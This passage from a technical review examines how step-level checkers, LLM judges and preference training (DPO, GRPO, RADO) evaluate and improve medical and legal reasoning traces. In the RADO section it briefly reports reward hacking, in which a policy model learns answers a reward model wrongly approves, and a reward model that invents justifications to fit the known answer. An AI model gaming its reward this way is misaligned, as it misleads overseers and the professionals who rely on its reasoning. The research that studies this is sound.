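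These results measure final answers, so they do not show how often Med-TIV finds the faulty step. A verdict could earn a reward even if it rejected a bad trace for the wrong reason. But Med-TIV has a practical advantage over a bare score, because a doctor can read its objection and open the documents it relies on.

### LLM judges on real urology cases

The urology benchmark uses mistakes that a model made on its own. A small Qwen model recommended the next clinical step in 40 real paediatric cases and explained why. Two physicians, one senior and one junior, labelled 160 of the resulting 305 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain, meaning vague, incomplete or only partly true. The benchmark counts the incorrect and uncertain segments together as 145 problematic segments.

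Several LLM judges then labelled the same segments. GPT-5.4-mini recognised about 63 of the 145 problematic segments (a true negative rate of 0.434), Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 59 (0.407) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 22 (0.152). Four open models also did badly, with true negative rates from 0.041 to 0.228.

Part of the shortfall may come from the instructions. The physicians could mark a segment as uncertain, while the judges had to choose between correct and incorrect and weren't told to reject statements that were merely incomplete. Even if every segment the judges caught was one of the 74 incorrect ones, GPT-5.4-mini would have found 85% of those, but Gemini only 30%.

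*Reference-Free Evaluation* attributes the failure to open-ended clinical reasoning, since some judges did much better on olympiad mathematics. GPT-5.4-mini did, with a true negative rate of 0.857 in mathematics. But Claude reached only 0.456 and Gemini 0.222, so those two seem to accept too much in both fields.

On MedPRMBench, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 82.5% of the planted errors, about twice Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on the urology cases. The models and instructions differed, but planted errors may also be easier to spot than a plausible remark that leaves out something important. All these judges predate current flagship models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

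### Searching a graph of support

*Reference-Free Evaluation* proposes giving the language model a narrower job. The model no longer decides whether a segment is right, only whether one piece of text supports another. An ordinary program does the rest:

1. It treats the case description as the first segment and the pieces of the trace as the others.
2. It pairs each later segment with one or two earlier ones, and the language model labels the relation. The earlier text may establish the later claim, make it plausible, give it too little support or contradict it.
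3. It keeps the first two relations as links in a graph, but drops a link of mere plausibility if the nearest supporting segment is three or more places back.
4. It works backwards from each segment. Any one set of supporting segments is enough, but every member of that set must itself trace back to the case description.

A segment is "supported" if it passes, an "orphan" if it has no usable links, and "unsupported" if all its links lead to a dead end.

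In the case of the boy with the narrowed urinary opening, the trace also mentions a varicocele, a swelling of the veins around the testicle, and the program marked this remark as supported. The later advice to reassure the family depended on this remark and on a claim that an emergency was unlikely. The program marked that claim as an orphan, so the advice failed the check. The physicians also rejected the advice, but they had accepted the claim about emergencies, so the program reached the right verdict partly through a false alarm.

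The table compares its best result with the judges' results. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so a checker that is good at only one of the two tasks gets a low score.

| Method | Good segments accepted | Problematic segments caught | Balanced score | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search, using GPT-OSS-120B | 0.525 | 0.641 | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | 0.819 | 0.434 | 0.568 | 0.627 |
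| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.900 | 0.407 | 0.560 | 0.654 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 0.975 | 0.152 | 0.263 | 0.564 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The graph search has the best balanced score, but only by a small margin, and it is not far above chance. By the simple average, two of the judges are better at separating good segments from bad ones. The claim that the graph gives a more reliable signal therefore seems too strong. The graph search catches more problematic segments mainly because it rejects more segments overall, including almost half of the good ones.

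Between 38% and 46% of the medical segments were orphans, depending on which model labelled the links. One likely reason is that doctors rely on knowledge they don't write down. For example, a doctor knows from textbooks that varicoceles can ache, but nothing in a patient's notes establishes it. The method also does not check facts, so a false early statement can support everything after it. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can see which link is missing.

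### Scoring and correcting legal steps

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, applied step checking to court decisions. They collected 58,130 Hong Kong cases and had GPT-4 extract the claim, the facts, the points in dispute, the court's reasoning and the judgment. Their system first identifies the disputes in a case and then reasons towards a decision on the claim. A verifier gives each step three scores:

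- Correctness is whether the step agrees with the facts and follows legal logic.
- Progressiveness is whether it moves the analysis towards a judgment.
- Potential is how often continuations from the step reach the court's actual decision.

GPT-4 produced the training labels for correctness and progressiveness by comparing steps with the court's reasoning, while the labels for potential came from sampling. Each step's overall score is the lowest of the three, and the system treats anything below 0.5 as an error. A step that scores 0.3 for correctness, 0.8 for progressiveness and 0.9 for potential would pass on its average of 0.67, but it fails because its lowest score is 0.3. Using the lowest score is a sensible defence against false steps that happen to lead to the right result.

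The potential score causes a different problem in law. A sound point in favour of the losing side makes the court's actual decision less likely, so it may score badly even though a good judgment would address it. Still, including potential made the verifier more accurate. On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the verifier was right 85.7% of the time with all its scores and 78.3% without potential, a larger drop than from removing either of the other scores. The project's annotators were undergraduate law students, so its labels carry less authority than those of practising lawyers would.

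When a step fails, the system assigns the error to one of eight types and applies a matching fix. It retrieves statutes and precedents if a legal principle was misapplied, traces the step back to the evidence if it conflicts with the facts, and runs a calculation if the amount of compensation is wrong. In one case, a woman slipped in a railway station and sued the operator. The system first assumed strict liability, under which the operator would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. It then retrieved the Occupiers Liability Ordinance, which requires only reasonable care. The operator had arranged regular inspections and cleaning, so the system changed its analysis and rejected the claim.

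LegalReasoner agreed with the court in 80.27% of the Hong Kong test cases, compared with 72.37% for the same base model fine-tuned to predict judgments directly. Without verification and correction, it reached 74.49%, so checking and correcting the steps accounts for most of the gain. Replacing the specialised verifier with a general LLM judge lowered agreement by only 1.87 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate how well the system would predict judgments before a trial. GPT-4 had added information from the court's reasoning to the facts of each case, so that they would be enough to explain the decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the facts did not give away the result, but a lawyer advising a client does not yet know which evidence the judge will accept. The figures also measure only whether the predicted outcome matched the court's, and a system can predict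 a judgment correctly for reasons the judge would reject.

### Comparing a trace with a physician's reasoning

*DiReCT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) starts from what physicians would have written, whereas all the checkers above start from what the model wrote. Nine physicians annotated 511 hospital notes covering 25 disease categories, and three senior experts checked their work. For each diagnosis, the physicians marked the relevant observations and explained how each one supported the diagnosis or a step towards it, following published guidelines. A note has 8.5 such observations on average.

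Researchers can use this reference to count what a model left out. The completeness score is the number of observations that both the model and the physicians list, divided by the number that either lists. If the physicians list eight, the model lists seven, and five observations appear on both lists, the score is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, named the right diagnosis in 61% of cases but scored only 0.39 for completeness. When the test also required the explanation and the diagnosis it supported to match, the score fell to 0.21, or 0.27 if the model had the guideline criteria. In one case of bleeding in the brain, it treated a temporary loss of vision as proof of a stroke caused by a clot and gave too little weight to the blood visible deep in the brain.

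A low score does not always mean bad reasoning, because two doctors can reach the same diagnosis through different sound reasoning and DiReCT records only one version. The physicians also added plausible observations to 73 notes that lacked enough evidence for the diagnosis, so the evidence in those notes is more complete than in real ones.

### What a passed trace certifies

If a good checker passes every step, a hospital or law firm has some evidence that the trace agrees with the record, that its medical or legal claims are true, and that each step follows from the earlier ones. That evidence is stronger if the checker rarely misses errors of the relevant kind and its developers measured this on real mistakes. A pass does not show that the trace covers everything it should, or that the steps determined the answer. A perturbation test is needed to show that the steps determined the answer.

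A trace for a woman with severe kidney impairment might contain four steps: she has type 2 diabetes, her blood sugar is too high, metformin is a standard first treatment, and she should therefore start metformin. The first three steps are true, and the fourth seems to follow. But no step mentions her kidney impairment, which makes metformin unsafe for her, so the checker has no sentence to mark as false. To reject the last step, it would have to work out for itself what a safe prescription depends on, which amounts to solving the case again.

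Missing premises are hard to catch for a similar reason. For example, a trace may include the argument that a supplier's claim fails because the supplier gave notice after the deadline. This follows only if the contract makes timely notice a condition of the claim. A lawyer who knows many such contracts may supply that premise without realizing it, and an LLM judge could do the same. The graph search would be more likely to mark the gap, but it also marks the many harmless gaps that any competent reader can fill.

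In MedPRMBench, the trained model flagged 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with a missing safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Including examples of missing safety checks in training raised detection of that error by about 20 percentage points, while doing the same for missing prerequisites raised it by only 7.

A more direct remedy is to compare the trace with a list of what it ought to cover. DiReCT has the physicians' observations for this, and LegalReasoner has the points in dispute, so it can count any unanswered point as an error. A hospital could likewise require any trace that recommends metformin to state the patient's kidney function. Such a list only covers dangers that someone has already thought of.

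## Training on experts' comparisons of reasoning

A doctor who never thought to put kidney function on a checklist may still notice that it is missing when she compares two traces and only one mentions it. Similarly, a senior law partner can usually tell which of two memos on a late-notice clause argues better, but would struggle to write a rule that scores every possible memo.

Comparisons are attractive for training because they turn this kind of judgement into data without requiring experts to agree on a scale. The expert marks one of two responses as better, so a harsh marker and a lenient one can still choose the same response. That advantage may be small, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained little of the variation in their marks.

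Doctors and lawyers rarely make these comparisons, though. In the medical and legal studies below, most of the preferences came from language models and answer keys.

### From a choice to a training signal

Developers usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to paired choices. It gives each response a score *s* and predicts how likely an expert is to prefer response A to response B:

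P(A preferred to B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, about 0.73 if A scores 1 point higher, and about 0.95 if A scores 3 points higher. Developers fit the reward model's scores to the choices that people made.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. A response scores well if the model has become more likely to write it since this stage of training began. Putting those scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

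loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

- *x* is the question, *y*⁺ the preferred response and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a change in probability counts. A small β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.
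- log is the natural logarithm.

At the start the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the logarithm is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred response, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1, and their difference is 0.3. The preference probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.554.

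### Why a bad step can be reinforced

The probability of a trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Every token in the preferred trace therefore gets the same upward push, and every token in the rejected trace gets an equal downward push. In the example, the size of each push is β × (1 − 0.574), or about 0.043.

Suppose a doctor compares two traces for the 58-year-old man in the stroke example. In the first, the model infers hypertension from his creatinine, reads diabetes from the notes, reaches the correct score of 2 and recommends the drug. In the second, it reads hypertension correctly from the notes but misses the diabetes and stops at 1. She prefers the first trace because its advice is right. Because her choice doesn't identify which step she liked, DPO makes the creatinine inference more likely, along with the sound steps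 around it, and makes the second trace's correct reading of hypertension less likely.

Two things limit the damage. If both traces open with exactly the same words, the pushes on those words cancel. Over thousands of pairs, a bad step that appears equally often in preferred and rejected traces should also gain little overall. But a bad step that tends to lead to the right answer will keep appearing in preferred traces.

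### Scoring a response against its group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several responses at once. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and a reward model or a program gives each a reward *r*. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how far it is above or below the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

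If one of four responses gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Training then maximises the group's average of this quantity:

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* ) − β*D*

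Here ρ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range (0.8 to 1.2 when ε is 0.2) so that one batch of responses cannot change the model too much. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

GRPO doesn't need an expert during training because any expert judgement is already in the reward. Standard GRPO has the same weakness as DPO, because it gives every step in a response the same advantage.

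### What researchers put side by side

The simplest pair is two complete traces with different conclusions. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for one of the methods they tested in *From Answers to Arguments*. They sampled several traces for each medical case, and a program ranked any trace whose final diagnosis matched the published one above any trace whose diagnosis did not. This takes little work, but the faulty stroke trace would count as a good example because the program checks only the diagnosis.

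A pair of traces is more informative when both reach the same conclusion. The clean and faulty stroke traces both end at 2, so an expert who prefers the clean one must be responding to the reasoning, or at least to how it reads. Someone has to read both traces to label the pair, because an answer key would score them the same.

Comparisons may also add little once a model has studied good examples. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,354 cases, mostly of rare skin diseases, from dermatology journals and used a language model to turn each report into step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning three models on 5,154 of these cases raised their diagnostic accuracy by between 53% and 152% in relative terms. Further training using DPO with 10,000 preference pairs raised accuracy by less than 0.6%, or fewer than five extra correct diagnoses in 771 test cases. A related method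 that also trains the model to treat each response as simply good or bad did not improve diagnosis. These models had already learned from worked solutions, so the results do not show how much comparisons could help a model that had not.

In *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared single next steps instead of whole reasoning traces. Their model, DxDirector, starts with a patient's vague complaint and decides what to find out next. It answers medical knowledge questions itself and asks a physician for anything that needs an examination or a test. To build pairs, the researchers had the model propose three next steps from the same point in a case and followed each to a final diagnosis. A step scored 0 if the diagnosis was wrong. If it was right, the step scored 10 divided by the number of requests made to physicians along the way. DPO then trained the model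 to prefer the reasoning behind the higher-scoring step.

The alternatives share the same earlier steps, so this training cannot reinforce an earlier bad step. However, the scoring is debatable because, when two routes reach the right diagnosis, it always ranks the one with fewer requests higher, even if a careful doctor would have ordered the extra test to rule out something dangerous. DxDirector did better than much larger models of its time, including GPT-4o, in simulated consultations, but that result reflects all three stages of its training, not only the comparisons.

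**Attempts at self-correction.** In *Med-REFL*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. For each exam question, a model explored a tree of possible steps. The researchers scored each step by the share of paths through it that ended correctly, minus the share that ended wrongly. By that measure, the false creatinine step from the sampling example would score 0.75 and the true step about age 0.25. In the main kind of training pair, both traces contain a mistake and an attempt to fix it. The preferred trace moves to a branch that ends correctly, and the rejected trace moves to another wrong step.

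Training on about 33,000 pairs, some of them ordinary pairs of right and wrong traces, raised accuracy by an average of 2.25 percentage points across seven models and seven medical tests. But the preferred traces contain deliberate mistakes, and DPO also makes those mistakes more likely, except where the rejected trace has the same mistake in the same words. A hospital might reasonably want a model that doesn't make the mistakes in the first place.

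**Parts of an argument.** Zhan and colleagues' own method relies on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of what an argument contains. For the man in the stroke example, the parts could be:

- Data: his notes record hypertension and type 2 diabetes.
- Warrant, the link from the data to the conclusion: both conditions raise the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation, and an anticoagulant lowers it.
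- Backing: the guideline recommends an anticoagulant for men who score 2 or more.
- Rebuttal: a history of serious bleeding would count against the drug.
- Qualifier: the advice is provisional until someone has checked his bleeding risk.
- Claim: he should take an anticoagulant.

In a diagnosis, the rebuttal is the list of other diseases that could explain the findings. DeepSeek-R1 wrote several versions of each part, an LLM judge scored them from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the best versions into one argument. They then trained smaller models to imitate these arguments in three stages, first the data and alternative diagnoses, then the justification, and finally the qualified conclusion. This method uses comparisons to choose the training examples, but it trains the smaller models only on the best versions, not on pairs.

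With a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the judge scored the reasoning 72.8 out of 100 after this training, 71.2 after DPO and 73.1 after GRPO. Clinicians rated a sample and scored the model trained in three stages well above the GRPO version. These results don't show that imitation works as well as or better than training on experts' comparisons, because the DPO and GRPO versions had also started by imitating the complete arguments, and their later training was based on whether the diagnosis was right, not on the quality of the argument. Nobody tested pairs in which the preferred trace was simply better argued.

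### Comparing steps taken with similar evidence

*FaithMed* combines GRPO with comparisons between individual steps. Its criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine: ask a clear clinical question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. Clinicians helped design 26 initial criteria. An automatic procedure merged overlapping criteria, removed those that almost every trace met or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. A medical expert's final edits left 15. During training, a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked whether each step met the relevant criteria.

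The training method scores a step against other steps that the model took after seeing similar evidence, so that a first search is not penalized for lacking evidence that only a later step could use. In one example, the answer depends on how many signs of body-wide inflammation a patient with a lung infection has. The trained model searched for the exact thresholds for those signs. An untrained model searched for the symptoms and treatment of the underlying fungal disease, which would not settle the question.

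Each step's total advantage has two parts:

total advantage = outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

The outcome advantage is the ordinary GRPO figure for the whole trace, based on whether the final answer was right. The process advantage measures how the step compares with similar steps. Because the process advantage has a small weight, training can still reinforce a poor step in a trace with the right answer almost as strongly as a good one. For example, if the trace has an outcome advantage of 1 and the poor step has a process advantage of −2, the total for that step is 0.9. The process advantage matters most when all eight attempts at a question are right or all are wrong, because the outcome advantage is then zero.

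Even so, adding step comparisons to training on outcomes raised average accuracy on seven medical tests from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-weight model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-weight model. When the researchers gave the process reward to whole traces instead of individual steps, accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8% respectively, so almost all the gain came from attaching each judgement to the right step.

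The traces also met more of the criteria. The smaller model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 20.6 to 38.8, and its score for assessing its decision rose from 6.6 to 17.5. Training targeted these same criteria, so part of the improvement may be skill at satisfying them. The score of 17.5 shows that the traces still seldom included a proper review of the conclusion.

### Who supplied the preferences

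| Study | What it compares | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, DPO version | Whole traces | A program that checks the diagnosis |
| Xu and colleagues, DxDirector | Next steps from the same point | The known answer and the number of requests to physicians |
| Yang and colleagues | Successful and failed self-corrections | The known answer, with a language model locating errors |
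| Zhan and colleagues, Toulmin method | Versions of each part of an argument | An LLM judge |
| *FaithMed* | Steps taken with similar evidence | An LLM judge using criteria that clinicians helped design |

No clinician in these studies read two reasoning traces and chose one. Clinicians had more influence on FaithMed than on the others, but they wrote general criteria and did not judge particular cases. This is probably because expert review is slow. A dermatologist who reviewed reasoning for Liu and colleagues' dataset needed 30 to 45 minutes per case. At that speed, one person would need several years to read both traces in 10,000 pairs.

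### RADO's three models

Tan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *RADO*, tried to use human effort more economically, by having people check mainly the cases that a model picks out as doubtful. RADO stands for Reasoning Audit-Driven Optimization, and the researchers tested it in law, medicine and finance. It rests on the idea that finding one error in an argument is easier than writing an argument without any. It uses three models, all built from the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model:

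- The policy model answers the questions. It is the model that a doctor or lawyer would eventually use.
- The reward model reads the question, the known correct answer and the policy model's response. It gives the reasoning 0 or 1, gives the final answer 0 or 1, and explains both scores.
- The audit model reads the reward model's evaluation and decides whether it is right. It can search the web and run calculations.

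Training goes through four stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes example evaluations for 2,000 questions and example audits for another 2,000. People check them, and the reward and audit models learn to imitate them.
2. The policy model answers 4,000 more questions, and the reward model evaluates each answer eight times. The audit model approves some of these evaluations and rejects others. Approved and rejected evaluations form preference pairs, and the reward model trains on them with DPO.
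3. People review evaluations that the audit model rejected, along with approved ones that gave full marks. If the audit model was wrong, they correct its reasoning and label. If the reward model was wrong, they supply a better evaluation to form a new pair. Both models then train again. The researchers ran this loop twice.
4. The policy model trains with GRPO, using the finished reward model's scores.

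RADO's preference pairs therefore compare two evaluations of a trace, not two traces. This is closer to training an examiner than training a student.

Human reviewers corrected about 20% of the samples they checked, a substantial share. Tan and colleagues call these reviewers experts, but in their appendix they mention the heavy workload of labelling and then credit the paper's first three authors, who work in a school of software and microelectronics. The people who settled the disputed medical and legal cases may therefore not have been doctors or lawyers.

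### What earns a reward in RADO

In the last stage, the policy model's reward is a product:

reward = format × reasoning × answer

Each factor is 0 or 1. The format factor is 1 if the response has its reasoning and answer in the required places. A response with the right answer but faulty reasoning scores 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, the same as a response that is wrong throughout. If the factors were added, it would still score 2 out of 3. Multiplying the factors directly fixes the problem in the stroke example, provided the reward model detects the false step.

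The product also has drawbacks. A trace gets no reward if sound reasoning ends in the wrong answer or if an otherwise good argument contains one small slip. A single 0 for reasoning also gives the policy model no information about which step was wrong.

RADO also cannot learn from questions without an agreed answer, where expert comparisons would be most useful, because its reward model requires the correct answer. The audit model receives only the evaluation, not the original question or trace, so it cannot check whether the evaluation quotes the trace accurately.

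One of Tan and colleagues' examples shows how these weaknesses can combine. A contract clause waives all claims for punitive, exemplary and statutory damages. The question is whether the clause caps liability, which "includes time limitation for the counterparty to bring claims or maximum amount for recovery". The policy model answered no, because the clause sets no time limit or maximum amount. The dataset's answer is yes. The reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer 0, on the grounds that excluding some kinds of damages effectively limits liability. The audit model searched the web, found that lawyers treat such waivers as one way to limit liability, and approved the evaluation.

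A lawyer could defend either answer. The policy model's reasoning followed the words of the question closely, and an examiner who had not seen the answer key might well have accepted it. Tan and colleagues report that their reviewers corrected a related fault, in which the reward model generates a made-up justification for a bad trace because it supports the known answer.

### Results in law and medicine

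The researchers trained separate versions for each field. LegalBench includes questions on interpreting contracts and applying legal rules. The medical part of MMLU has 272 exam questions, and PubMedQA has questions about whether a research paper's abstract supports a conclusion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version | LegalBench | MMLU, medicine | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.86 | 75.36 | 62.40 |
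| GRPO on the original data, no audit model | 77.33 | 74.47 | 71.43 |
| RADO, audit model without tools | 77.20 | 74.81 | 60.81 |
| RADO, complete | 81.11 | 80.54 | 80.39 |

In law, RADO gained 7.25 percentage points over the starting model. Ordinary GRPO gained almost half as much, so the audit model and the human review probably account for the rest. After one round, the legal version scored 77.28 on MMLU and the medical version 78.21. Repeating the loop also helped, but a third round added almost nothing in law and slightly lowered the medical score.

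RADO also beat GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, on all three tests. It led by 11 points in law but by only 1 point, or about three questions, on MMLU.

Without web search and calculation, the audit model seems to have made the policy model worse at medicine. The policy model ended below its starting point on both medical tests, although it still improved in law. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model learns to write responses that the reward model wrongly approves. That is plausible, because an audit model that relies on memory may share the reward model's medical mistakes.

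The size of the effect needs more explanation, though. On MMLU, the version without tools scored only 0.55 points below the starting model, a difference of one or two questions. An appendix table gives the starting model's MMLU score as 62.40, which would mean no fall at all, but that number was probably copied by mistake from PubMedQA. On PubMedQA, the version without tools scored almost 20 points below the complete version, even though the fully trained audit model searched the web in only about 10% of cases and PubMedQA supplies the abstract that the model needs. Other researchers should repeat this test before anyone relies on the figure.

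### Whether the reasoning improved

Tan and colleagues also had four models rate the traces from 1 to 7 for completeness, safety and factual accuracy. They conclude that RADO has the best reasoning in every field, but their figures do not fully support this.

| Judge | RADO, law | Best other model, law | RADO, medicine | Best other model, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.40 | 6.38 | 6.72 | 6.66 |
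| GPT-5.1 | 6.37 | 6.42 | 6.69 | 6.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.61 | 6.52 | 6.84 | 6.75 |
| RADO's own audit model | 6.42 | 6.26 | 6.82 | 6.57 |

In law, GPT-5.1 rated GPT-OSS-20B above RADO, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the two only 0.02 points apart. In finance, Gemini rated GPT-OSS-20B slightly higher. In medicine, RADO leads with every judge, but by no more than 0.06 points with the two judges that had no part in its training. Its largest leads are in the scores from its own audit model, which helped shape the reward it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3.2 is not independent either, because it wrote the first examples for the reward and audit models.

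Three experts with doctorates and financial backgrounds also rated traces on 20 financial questions and gave RADO an average of 6.40, close to the models' ratings. No doctors or lawyers rated the medical and legal traces. The evidence that RADO answers more questions correctly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gives better reasons.

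## What comparisons fail to teach

When an expert compares two responses, the training data record which was better but not by how much. A response can lose because of a clumsy sentence or because it recommends a dangerous drug, and the data record both losses the same way. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that this missing information can leave a model far worse than it could have been, even if the experts make unlimited comparisons without error.

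### How rankings can favour the wrong strategy

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three questions and three strategies. Suppose the questions concern three patients with type 2 diabetes, the third of whom has severe kidney impairment. Strategy A is to recommend metformin immediately. Strategy B is to assume the patient's kidneys are failing and avoid metformin. Strategy C is to check the kidney results first, which makes the response longer and a little harder to read. The model has no way to identify beforehand which patients need the check, so it has to use one strategy for all of them.

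The table gives invented values for each response, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). A strategy also earns two ranking points each time it comes first for a patient and one point each time it comes second.

| Strategy | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prescribe immediately | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B: always avoid metformin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
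| C: check the kidneys first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value, but A has the most ranking points. C loses narrowly to A twice and beats it by a wide margin once, and the rankings don't record those margins. Adding up ranking points is a voting method called the Borda count, and earlier research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that standard training with a reward model is equivalent to it. Such training would therefore choose A, and the third patient would get a dangerous drug.

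More comparisons would not help. If each of C's responses were worth only 0.1, experts would still rank the strategies in the same order for every patient, but A would be the right choice. No method that uses only the rankings can tell these two situations apart.

The example depends on the model being unable to tell the patients apart. A model that could tell them apart would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3, and it could learn to do this from the rankings alone.

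### The theorem and its assumptions

The general result assumes that pretraining gives the model a fixed number of strategies, *m*, and that post-training only changes which strategy the model uses for which question. Zhao and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training mostly reinforces existing abilities, though they acknowledge that researchers still debate this. The result also assumes that every response has a numerical value, and that there are far more possible questions than strategies or internal categories the model can sort them into.

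Under these assumptions, take any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons. There is always some set of values for which

average value of the best attainable model ÷ average value of the trained model ≥ *c*√*m*

where *c* is a positive constant. With four times as many strategies, the guaranteed gap is twice as large.

The proof divides the questions into groups that the model cannot reliably tell apart, each with a different top-ranked strategy. The training method uses the rankings to choose a mix of strategies, so there is always some group whose top-ranked strategy is seldom used. The proof then gives that strategy almost all the value for that group and the other strategies almost none, while making all strategies nearly equal in value for the remaining groups. These values are consistent with the rankings, so the method could not have detected from the rankings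 that its mix was a poor choice.

This worst-case result means that comparisons aren't guaranteed to work for every goal, but it does not show that medicine or law is one of the bad cases. Nobody knows how many strategies a real model has, so a hospital can't use the formula to estimate its own loss.

Experts' inconsistency might reveal how close two responses are. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, experts would prefer A to C only 52% of the time for each of the first two patients, where the values differ by 0.1, but they would prefer C 69% of the time for the third. C would win about 55% of its comparisons with A over all three patients, so the experts' inconsistency would make the data favor C, the better strategy.

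However, this works only if inconsistency follows that formula. Zhao and colleagues show that under a similar formula, where the odds depend on the ratio of the two values, the worst-case gap grows in proportion to *m* rather than its square root. Odds of 9 to 1 could then mean values of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.009 and 0.001, so the data would not show which questions matter most. Doctors also disagree for reasons unrelated to the size of a difference, such as the ambiguous wording in some HealthBench cases.

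*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that no method using only rankings can always select the best available model. In an experiment that tracked 100 individual examples during DPO training, performance on some of them got steadily worse. The training traded performance on some questions for performance on others, without any data on which ones mattered more.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is for experts to call a comparison a tie unless one response is much better. If they treated differences of up to 0.2 as ties and split the ranking points, C would get 4.5 points, A 3 and B 1.5. This helps only where a coarse distinction between good and bad is enough. The more promising remedy is to also collect a few numerical scores, for example by having experts flag especially poor responses. In theory, the number of scores needed grows only with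 the square of the logarithm of *m*, so going from a thousand strategies to a million would require four times as many scores.

### Why careful reasoning resembles the losing strategy

A model that rechecks its work makes every answer slightly longer and less clear, but occasionally avoids a serious mistake. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes backtracking a strategy like C. When they asked an AI model to look for backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's responses to ten problems, most of the backtracking it found corrected no error. DeepSeek-R1 apparently can't detect when rechecking is necessary, so it rechecks often.

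This habit may make reasoning models more robust. Zhao and colleagues inserted the word "not" into two models' output every 100 tokens. An ordinary Qwen model's accuracy fell from 40% to 28%, while the accuracy of a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed at 56%.

They then tested whether comparisons would discourage backtracking. For problems from two benchmarks, they paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro judged the pairs in place of a human annotator, given either standard instructions or a short request to pick the better solution.

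| Pairs compared | Instructions | Direct response preferred, LiveBench | Direct response preferred, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct and longest backtracking | Standard | 52% | 78% |
| Shortest direct and longest backtracking | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest of each kind | Standard | 56% | 72% |
| Shortest of each kind | Short | 70% | 78% |

The preference in the first two rows may partly reflect a dislike of length, since the standard instructions explicitly discourage long or rambling answers. But the direct response still won most comparisons when the researchers used only the shortest response of each kind.

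The experiment tests only half of the argument, because both responses in each pair were correct. These pairs are like the first two diabetes patients, for whom the check makes no difference. The experiment left out pairs in which the direct response reached a wrong answer, where a backtracking response would presumably win. It also used only mathematics and general reasoning problems, and a doctor might value a second look at a drug dose more than Gemini valued backtracking on those problems.

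Developers who know they want backtracking can instruct annotators to reward it, or build pairs that favour it, as Med-REFL did with its self-correction pairs. Neither method helps with good habits that nobody has identified yet.

### Four training methods on infertility records

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on 8,201 patient records from one hospital in China. An 8-billion-parameter medical model received a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history. It had to write out its reasoning and then give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a protocol for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose.

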